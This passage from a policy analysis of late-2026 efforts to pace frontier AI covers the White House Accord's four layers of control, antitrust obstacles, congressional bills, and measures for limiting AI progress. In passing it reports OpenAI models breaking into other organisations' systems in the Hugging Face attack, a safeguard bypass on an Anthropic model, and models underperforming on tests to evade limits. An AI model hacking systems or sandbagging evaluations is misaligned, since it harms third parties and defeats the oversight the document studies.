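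The claim that no company can slow down alone is too strong if it includes short delays. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for more than a month after the attack, and Anthropic announced in November that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks. Neither waited for its competitors. The claim is more convincing for a slowdown of a year or two, which is what Amodei wants.

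### The AI Force

On 19 September, Trump announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response when AI systems get out of control, according to 凤凰网. In the same remarks, he promised not to do anything that might stifle AI. By 4 October, the body was apparently called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice-President J.D. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

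The Force's announced job begins after something has gone wrong, so it is not a tool for pacing AI. It could still help an international effort by serving as the U.S. end of the incident channel with China, because Clayton has access to intelligence on foreign systems and Bessent leads the AI talks. The administration does not appear to have publicly connected the Force to the channel or required companies to report incidents to the Force.

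### The White House Accord

The administration's main offer came on 29 September, when Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord consists of one page of text and one page of signatures.

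Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. **An internal checking team.** Its staff confirm that the controls and monitoring work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
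3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This independent body assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A committee of the board.** Independent directors receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The Hugging Face incident shows how the layers should work together. OpenAI had failed to switch on a monitor that belongs to the first layer. Under the Accord, an internal team should have noticed that the monitor was off, and an outside auditor should have caught this if the team did not.

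The board committee also addresses the failure of OpenAI's leaders to recognise early signs of trouble. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. Such concerns would be harder to dismiss if a board committee heard directly from the auditors.

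The Accord therefore suits the danger better than the 30-day reviews do, because its controls start during training and should cover models that a company never plans to release. This partly addresses the concern of the OpenAI signatory who warned in July that rules for public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems.

The Accord has no legal force. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance spoke that day in favour of working with the companies instead of regulating them.

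People involved in the Accord disagreed about whether more steps should follow it. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. If the White House adopts Sacks's view, the July request could become harder to win, because officials could cite the Accord as proof that the problem is under control.

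The value of the audits will depend on the standards the auditors apply. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards themselves, so they will have a large say in how strict those standards are.

Set against the July request, the Accord does more for technical tools than for anything else.

| What the July signatories asked for | What the Accord provides |
|---|---|
| Support from the U.S. government | A presidential signature, but no new legal duties |
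| An international effort | Nothing; all six companies are American |
| Technical tools | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment, including during training |
| Governance tools | Outside audits, board committees and regular meetings on standards, without penalties |
| The ability to pace the whole frontier | No limit on speed and no event that would trigger one |

A company could satisfy all four layers, which would show whether it was monitoring its models properly, and still double its rate of progress every year. To turn the layers into a pacing system, companies would have to add a rule for what happens when monitoring finds a capability that nobody knows how to control. They would also have to share the auditors' findings outside the company. Findings from all four layers go no further than the company's own board, so a rival that reads about a clean audit has to rely on the company's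 account of what it covered.

The international part of the request is missing altogether. The administration's only comparable step is the dialogue with China, which Trump and Xi Jinping announced separately and which also sets no limit on development.

### Are the companies seeking protection from competitors?

Critics outside the government also objected to the July statement. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), a newsletter published two days after the statement, lists the early objections: regulatory capture, virtue signalling, naivety about China, and the oddity of an industry asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. The newsletter grants that all of them have merit.

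The accusation of regulatory capture predates the statement. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Vance voiced a similar suspicion the day after Trump's remarks at Doonbeg. He said he found it strange that so many frontier companies were "begging the government to regulate them", and he compared the situation to a Trojan horse.

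Dave Karpf, who has spent years dissecting the manifestos of technology executives, makes the most developed version of this argument. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he writes, but argues that Anthropic is winning the race and would gain from every part of Amodei's plan. Requiring everyone to adopt tests and audits Anthropic already uses would cost its competitors more than it costs Anthropic. In his view, Amodei also puts commerce ahead of his fear, since the company is still preparing to sell shares to the public.

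Anthropic's draft prospectus gives this point some support. According to Basu, the company described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

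Self-interest explains the July statement less well. Slightly more than half of the first-day signatories worked for companies other than Anthropic, including some much smaller ones. The statement also contains no rule that could favour anyone. A limit on the pace of frontier development would bind the leading firms first, and it would give the firms behind them time to catch up unless it also applied to them.

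The charge is stronger against a deal that the leading companies negotiate among themselves, since they could set a common speed that suits them all and add requirements that newcomers cannot afford. The risk of capture is therefore a good reason to keep the companies from writing the limits, but a weak one for refusing to build the tools, since enforcing even rules that the companies disliked would require them.

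### Should the industry set its own pace?

Karpf's main concern is that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. His example is the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf thinks monitoring without that backing would look more like the work of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001.

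Pay is part of the problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators with the same skills earn a fifth as much as the staff they work beside, they will sooner or later apply for a job at Anthropic, and they may hesitate to embarrass a company they hope to join. The money to match staff salaries would probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf also cites a critic who thinks METR has too few staff, is not really independent, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. Sacks, who disagrees with Karpf about most other things, has also questioned METR's independence.

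Both sides can find support in METR's inquiry at OpenAI. The investigators were unpaid and their report was unflattering, but OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry.

Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators, so he and Karpf agree on more than the article suggests. They disagree mainly about who should design the rules. Karpf would rather see existing regulators act, and cites an argument by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could already be much more aggressive in holding the industry liable for harm.

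The July signatories asked the government to support the effort, so their position is closer to Karpf's than Amodei's is. Karpf's criticism applies most strongly to the Accord, under which each company hires its own auditor and faces no fine for ignoring the findings.

### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

How much the United States can slow down without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead, which the administration has described very differently at different times. Trump has said repeatedly that the country is ahead "by a lot", whereas Sacks put the lead at six to nine months. If Trump is right, there is room for a modest slowdown.

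If Sacks is right, the United States has much less time to spare. Suppose American developers take an extra year to reach some level of capability, the lower end of what Amodei has in mind, while Chinese developers carry on as before. A lead of six to nine months would become a deficit of three to six months. This assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. To the extent that Chinese companies learn from American models and research, a slower United States would slow them too, and the loss would be smaller.

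Even a government that believed AI was dangerous might hesitate to announce a slowdown, because doing so could wipe out a large part of its citizens' savings. Axios estimated in July that roughly 40 per cent of the U.S. stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

All this makes a strong case against a long slowdown by the United States alone. The July signatories asked instead for an international effort, presumably because they saw the same problem. Nolan reports that some experts want a deal similar to nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides. It may be impossible to get China to accept and keep such a deal, but the United States could work on the tools in the meantime without losing any of its lead.

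### Is the request too weak?

Other critics thought the July statement asked for too little. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, told Nolan that it was "insane" to hand control of recursive self-improvement to a system that is not clearly aligned. People who hold this view do not think an option to slow down later is enough. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, had signed the statement but later accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted "decisive action now" to slow development, ABC News reported.

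Five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California published the most specific alternative, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), on 3 September, nine days before Amodei's essay. They describe themselves as the lead sponsors of the country's three strongest state laws on frontier AI. They call on all frontier laboratories to immediately establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties".

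Their letter goes further than the July statement. The July signatories thought the world might need to buy time, whereas Bores and colleagues think coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe. They also say the companies should work together until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken the race for capability, but they do not explain how anyone would measure this.

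They address the companies because they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act, and they insist that the framework would not replace state, federal or international measures. Their position is somewhat like that of Sacks, who also told the companies to go ahead, but they want outsiders to verify the result. Verification would give each company some reason to believe that the others were keeping to the deal.

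Like the Accord, the framework would not bind Chinese developers unless they joined, and no one could punish a company that left. It could also expose the companies to claims under federal antitrust law, which state legislators cannot change. The Accord has since met a small part of the legislators' demand by committing six companies to outside auditors and regular meetings, but it does not commit them to negotiate a pace.

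A stronger July statement might not have persuaded the administration either, since Trump explicitly refused Amodei's bolder request within a day. But the cautious wording also had a drawback, because the administration could ignore the July request without refusing it.

### Public opinion

An August Pew Research Center survey cited by 凤凰网 found that more than half of respondents were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

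The Pew survey suggests that unease about AI extends well beyond a few "negative forces", but it does not show public support for the July request. Job losses were among the main worries, and someone who fears losing a job may want protection at work but have no opinion on recursive self-improvement. Others may be uneasy about AI but not want the United States to slow down while China continues. To find out whether the public supports the signatories, a pollster would have to ask whether Americans would accept slower progress at home if China accepted the same limit and inspectors could verify compliance.

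## The legal powers a pacing effort would need in the United States

A government that asks other countries to limit their AI developers has to be able to limit its own. The American and Soviet governments owned the missiles they capped in 1972, but private companies own the American frontier models. If the United States and China agreed on a limit and an American developer ignored it, no current federal law would clearly allow the president to stop the training run. Chinese negotiators would know this and would have little reason to restrain their own companies in return. Any penalty for an American company that broke the limit would also have to come from domestic law.

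The July request requires much less legal authority. The government can already pay for research on measurement and inspection, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre can do much of that work. The government would need new powers only to use the resulting tools to slow companies down.

### Why an agreement between competitors may be illegal

If the companies agreed among themselves to slow down, they could violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these agreements almost automatically, including those that fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition. Sharing test methods or warnings about escaped agents would probably be lawful. An agreement to train or release models more slowly looks more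 like a limit on output, because customers would get weaker products than they would have under competition.

The U.S. government has sued over a joint slowdown before. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls. The defendants settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies would have a more sympathetic motive, but it might not help them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an association that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering could be dangerous. The Court held that defendants cannot justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

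This is why Amodei asked the government in September to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. He did not think officials needed to take part in the talks. Altman replied that the work could begin without an exemption or new legislation. Both may be right. Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in the companies' safety, which each company can do alone or with outside auditors, while a joint decision to slow down carries a much greater legal risk.

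### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. The plaintiffs argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement, mostly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals. They say a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less.

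The plaintiffs also allege that the coordination began with the July statement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down by its own choice, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer shares the fear behind the essay, warning that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the largest companies control its safety.

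The July statement is weak evidence for the plaintiffs because the signatories addressed it to the government. Since 1961, the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition. The exchange of 12 September is somewhat better evidence, but the plaintiffs still have to show that the companies agreed on something. Four executives who publicly share an opinion have not necessarily made a deal, and none of them had named a common speed or a date. Anthropic's later decision to delay its next model by at least six weeks would also be lawful if the company made it alone.

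The court does not appear to have ruled on any of this by early December 2026. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because antitrust law triples the damages. Suppose that 50 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a court finds that a slowdown made the service worth 5 per cent less. Each subscriber would lose $1 a month, or $600 million a year in total, and the companies would owe $1.8 billion. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise against any commitment specific enough to be useful.

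### Three ways to make coordination lawful

The quickest option is a business review letter. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to sue. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. But the letter does not bind private plaintiffs, so subscribers could still sue, and the department can change its position.

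Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government mobilise industry, offers better protection. If the president finds a direct threat to national defence, officials can invite companies to draw up a voluntary agreement. The attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. A company that follows the agreement then has a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate the distribution of protective equipment.

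Section 708 is an awkward fit for pacing, however. Congress wrote it for preparedness programmes and for expanding production, and a slowdown is close to the opposite of expansion. Officials could argue that controls against rogue AI agents are a form of preparedness, but a court might disagree. The agreement would also be voluntary, so a company that preferred to race could refuse to join.

A statute would be the most secure option. Congress could exempt exactly the conduct it wants, such as a joint delay that a regulator has approved, and require the companies to publish the terms. It could also offer partial protection, as in a 1984 law under which companies that register a joint research venture risk paying only actual damages instead of triple. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies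 in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026 but apparently lost it in later negotiations.

Most of the antitrust experts who addressed a formal exemption in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that hurt competition. Another worried that technology would soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance. At least one was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination.

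Guidance would be timely because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for antitrust, are rewriting their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026). The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for collective safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. That is probably true of common tests and incident reports. But because guidance only explains the law, it would do little for companies that want to slow down together.

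The administration shows no sign of helping. David Sacks accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned their sincerity in seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which the administration described as an attempt to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), a *Washington Monthly* article critical of Trump, also calls the request a ruse.

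Ferguson overlooks a good reason to ask for both regulation and an exemption. Regulation takes years, and an exemption could cover the time until it arrives. But the critics have a point that regulation matters more. If the government sets the limit, companies need no exemption to obey it, because following the law is not a conspiracy. One of the Chamber's experts reached a similar conclusion and recommended regulating AI in advance, since the developers had shown that their own incentives would not keep people safe.

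### What the executive branch can already do

The 30-day reviews under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 give the government early access to powerful models but no authority to block them. The reviews focus on cybersecurity, and officials are to develop benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permits.

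Trump had withdrawn an earlier version in May, hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in the race with China, as Just Security recounts. That spring, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". The FDA, the federal drug regulator, can keep a medicine off the market, but only because Congress gave it that power. Another Just Security article argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system for AI without a similar law, and that courts would quickly have blocked the attempt.

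Export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, can also take a model off the market. On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed the order, the Commerce Department used them against Anthropic. Brennan Center (2026) describes a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of the company's Mythos 5 model. A company that cannot check every user's nationality has to withdraw a model from everyone to be sure of complying. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models and restored them on 1 July.

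The ban was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Amazon's report that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards apparently triggered it. Because the government already had a bad relationship with Anthropic, outsiders could not easily tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt the company.

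Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a small number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration had pressed OpenAI to do this, but no published rule required it.

In October, the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a "de facto" licensing system, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The description fits the large companies' position, because after June a developer had to assume that the government could hold back a model it disliked, whatever the order promised. But under a normal licensing law, applicants know what they have to prove and how to appeal. Since the administration has kept its August framework secret, outsiders cannot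 tell whether it treats companies equally.

This secrecy would seriously handicap the United States in negotiations with other countries. Chinese officials could see that Washington had stopped two American models, but not what rule it had applied or whether it would stop others. A group of senators could not tell either, and in August they asked the administration, in the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which legal powers it was relying on and which officials made the decisions.

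### Why control over releases does not control the pace

If a company finishes a new model every four months and the government delays each release by 30 days, customers still get a new model every four months, each a month late. The company can use each model internally as soon as it is finished to help build the next one. The delay might reduce the company's income, and so its budget for chips, but the effect on research would be small and indirect.

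Export controls have the same gap, because a company that trains a model in the United States and uses it there has normally exported nothing. The one exception is that export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export. The senators asked in August whether the administration planned to use the rules this way. Such a rule could stop a laboratory's foreign researchers from working on the laboratory's models. It would slow companies that rely on foreign researchers, regardless of how dangerous their models are.

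President Biden used existing law to monitor AI training. His executive order of October 2023 relied on the government's power under the Defense Production Act to demand information from industry, and it required developers to report any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a president could restore the requirement without waiting for Congress. It would be useful for pacing, although it would only require developers to report training runs, not to delay them.

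A limit on AI training would almost certainly need a new law. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic and political importance. A rule that slowed the country's most valuable technology companies would surely count. Developers might also argue that a limit violates their freedom of speech, but that argument is weaker because a court might protect the ideas in an algorithm but not a model's trained parameters.

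### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
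|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before a model's release | Safety standards set by the government |
| Who does the testing | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power over pace | No direct limit | No direct limit | Limits on the growth of capabilities or on the inputs to development |
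| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer; Republican Celeste Maloy |
| Status in early December 2026 | Revised after its introduction in July | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act began with more Republican support than it has now. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties, seven weeks after publishing a much longer draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. That draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden many state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought this provision made it do more harm than good. Obernolte is still talking to Trahan but has not formally joined the revised bill.

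The July version already covered somewhat more than releases. Under the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The government would also license private organisations to check the largest developers. A *Washington Examiner* opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, defends using private checkers on the grounds that the necessary tests do not exist yet, so the government could not simply run them itself.

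That is a fair argument for letting several organisations develop tests, but someone in government still has to judge their work. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the July text created its regulator, an under secretary of commerce for AI security, in one line of the definitions. This official would have had to write the rules for companies' safety frameworks, license the checkers and police their conflicts of interest. The Commerce Department's testing centre has a $10 million budget and rapid turnover of directors, which shows that a title achieves little without staff and money.

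Schiff's MONITOR Act would make approval before release compulsory. Hashim and colleagues see this as turning the administration's current practice into law. Companies would benefit from knowing the rules, but this kind of approval has the same weakness as a 30-day review.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses pacing. Its evaluators would test models before companies use them internally and before they release them. The regulator could require human oversight of AI research and, as Hashim and colleagues read the draft, could in effect ban fully automated research. It could also set speed limits if someone finds a reliable way to measure speed. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so OpenAI would have been liable for an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

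Most of these measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the act on the first day of its new session in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs reserving this power for "a serious and immediate danger". Officials could therefore use it to stop a model in a crisis, but not to slow development beforehand. A shorter wait for reporting and government access would help, because companies could comply with both before anyone had agreed on a limit to the pace of development.

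In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and many other organisations set out minimum terms for a federal law. One of the organisations, Encode AI, had helped organise the July statement. Their letter (ARI, 2026) calls for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The SAFE AI draft comes closest to meeting these terms. The revised FRONTIER Act falls short on binding standards.

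#### What Anthropic has asked Congress to do

Anthropic's own proposals have varied in strength. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and called for mandatory outside testing of models above a certain amount of compute. Testers would assess the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block a model that failed, with protections against political favouritism. The ban on Fable 5 later that month showed why such protections matter.

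A more cautious draft bill, which the company had circulated to lawmakers, leaked in October. It would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The Hugging Face attack caused far less harm than that, so to block the same model, officials would have had to prove what it might do next. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was.

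In his November essay, Amodei returned to a stronger position with five principles for legislation. He wants developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. He also wants speed limits that would stop AI from fully taking over the work of building its successors, and a slower pace across the whole frontier. Risk assessments and audits would fit into any of the three proposals in Congress, but only the SAFE AI draft includes both embedded evaluators and speed limits. Anthropic's choice between supporting that draft and continuing to promote its own is the clearest test of whether it wants what the essay describes.

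The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help all three proposals. But a bill normally needs 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI draft therefore matters more than her single vote, though she is still its only Republican supporter.

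### What form an international promise could take

The United States can make an international promise in several ways, which differ in who has to approve it and whether it is legally binding.

| | U.S. approval | Binding in international law | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | Yes | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Executive agreement with Congress | The president and a majority in both houses | Yes | 1972 interim agreement on long-range missiles |
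| Executive agreement by the president alone | The president | Yes | 1963 hotline |
| Political commitment | The president or other officials | No | 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons |

Political commitments are the quickest to make and to break. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was one, and Trump abandoned it less than three years later without needing anyone's consent. Such commitments work best when neither side gives up much, as with an exchange of testing methods. A rival that slows its own companies takes a much greater risk and would want a firmer commitment.

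The president could make a legally binding executive agreement alone, but he can safely promise only what he already has the power to deliver. He could promise an incident channel, which officials can run themselves, but not a limit on training, because signing the agreement would not give him new power over OpenAI or Google. A 1961 law also forbids the president to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. Opponents could invoke it if a deal covered models that the Pentagon uses.

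Even a treaty might not bind the companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court confirmed that some treaties bind the country but cannot be enforced in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed such a law because its inspectors visit private chemical plants. The United States signed the convention in January 1993, the Senate approved it in April 1997, and Congress passed the law in October 1998. Treaties are also not necessarily permanent. President George W. Bush withdrew from the 1972 treaty on missile defence in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice.

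If AI research is close to being automated, almost six years is too long to wait for a treaty, but Congress could act without one. It could pass a limit that takes effect only when the president certifies that China has adopted an equivalent limit and that inspectors can check it. Since the nineteenth century, the Supreme Court has accepted laws that depend on a president's finding of fact. Until the certification, American companies could continue at their present speed, and U.S. negotiators could show Beijing that the limit was already law. A president who opposed the limit could refuse to certify, so Congress would have to decide how much discretion to allow.

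## How the pace of AI development could be measured and limited

A law or treaty that slows AI development has to specify a quantity and how fast it may grow. Otherwise, developers cannot tell whether they are complying, and inspectors cannot prove a violation. Choosing the quantity and learning to measure it are part of the tool-building that the July signatories requested, and this work can be done without slowing development.

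Several of the most detailed proposals come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as influencing when developers build AI above a chosen level of capability. But nobody knows exactly what a model can do until after it is trained, so many proposals instead limit an input to building it.

### Five quantities a limit could use

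| Quantity | What it captures | Who can observe it | How to game it | Effect of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The size of a training run | The developer and, roughly, its cloud provider | Split the run, or shift work to stages the rule omits | The same compute yields a stronger model |
| Compute spent on experiments | The effort put into finding improvements | The developer | Label the work as something else, or use outside chips | Each experiment may teach more, but fewer experiments also find fewer new algorithms |
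| Test scores | What a model can do | Anyone, for public models; the developer and its invited testers, for internal ones | Make the model underperform in tests | None, because scores include the gains |
| Share of research done by AI | How close research is to running itself | The developer | Have a person approve work that AI does | A better model achieves more with the same share |
| Time between model generations | How often a new model appears | Anyone, for releases only | Take bigger steps, or call a new model an update | Each step becomes bigger |

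Training compute is the easiest measure to calculate. Engineers multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens uses about 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the threshold in President Biden's reporting rule.

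A fixed limit on training compute weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability level every eight months. After two years, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP produces a model that would have taken eight times as much compute at the start. To hold capabilities steady, a regulator would have to cut the limit to an eighth of its original value. It would also need to know how fast algorithms were improving, and companies try to keep that secret.

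Limiting the compute available for experiments slows the search for better algorithms. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the shares. In their example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on making models more capable and 19 per cent on serving customers. They would cap the first share at 15 per cent and let the company use the rest for customers and safety research. The cap covers training, experiments and the AI agents that help with either.

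A cap on the share of compute that a company uses for capabilities research allows more of that research as the company buys more chips. A company that cuts the share from 64 to 15 per cent reduces its capabilities research by more than three-quarters, but it will be doing as much as before once it has 4.3 times as many chips. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests instead limiting spending on this research to 10 per cent of the company's compute spending at the end of 2026, a limit that would not rise as the company bought more chips.

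Both versions depend on sorting the jobs correctly. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean count such work towards the cap, which closes a loophole but could limit some safety research. On the proposal's website, they single out the dangers of uncounted chips and of capabilities work labeled as something else. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks that limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they are also fairly easy to game.

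The share of research that AI does is the measure most relevant to the signatories' worry about automated research, but it is also the hardest to obtain. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up work inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's research work was probably responsible for most of the increase. Google had found no significant speed-up at its laboratories in October, so AI may be accelerating research more at some companies than at others.

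METR estimates the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times. If a rule had forbidden anything faster than twice the old pace, METR could not have determined whether Anthropic was breaking it. Outsiders would find it harder still to tell, because they cannot see most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted this evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

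The time between model generations is easy to observe, but it is hard to define what counts as a generation. Under a rule that required four months between generations, an official would have to decide whether Google's four Gemini 4 models, launched within weeks of each other, were four generations or one. A developer could also comply by saving up its improvements for one large release.

### Slowing the growth of time horizons

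Test scores measure capability directly. METR's best-known score, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the longest time horizon of a public model is about 27 hours and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software.

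If the trend continues, the horizon after *t* months will be 27 × 2<sup>*t*/3.6</sup> hours. Suppose governments agree to lengthen the doubling time to 7.2 months.

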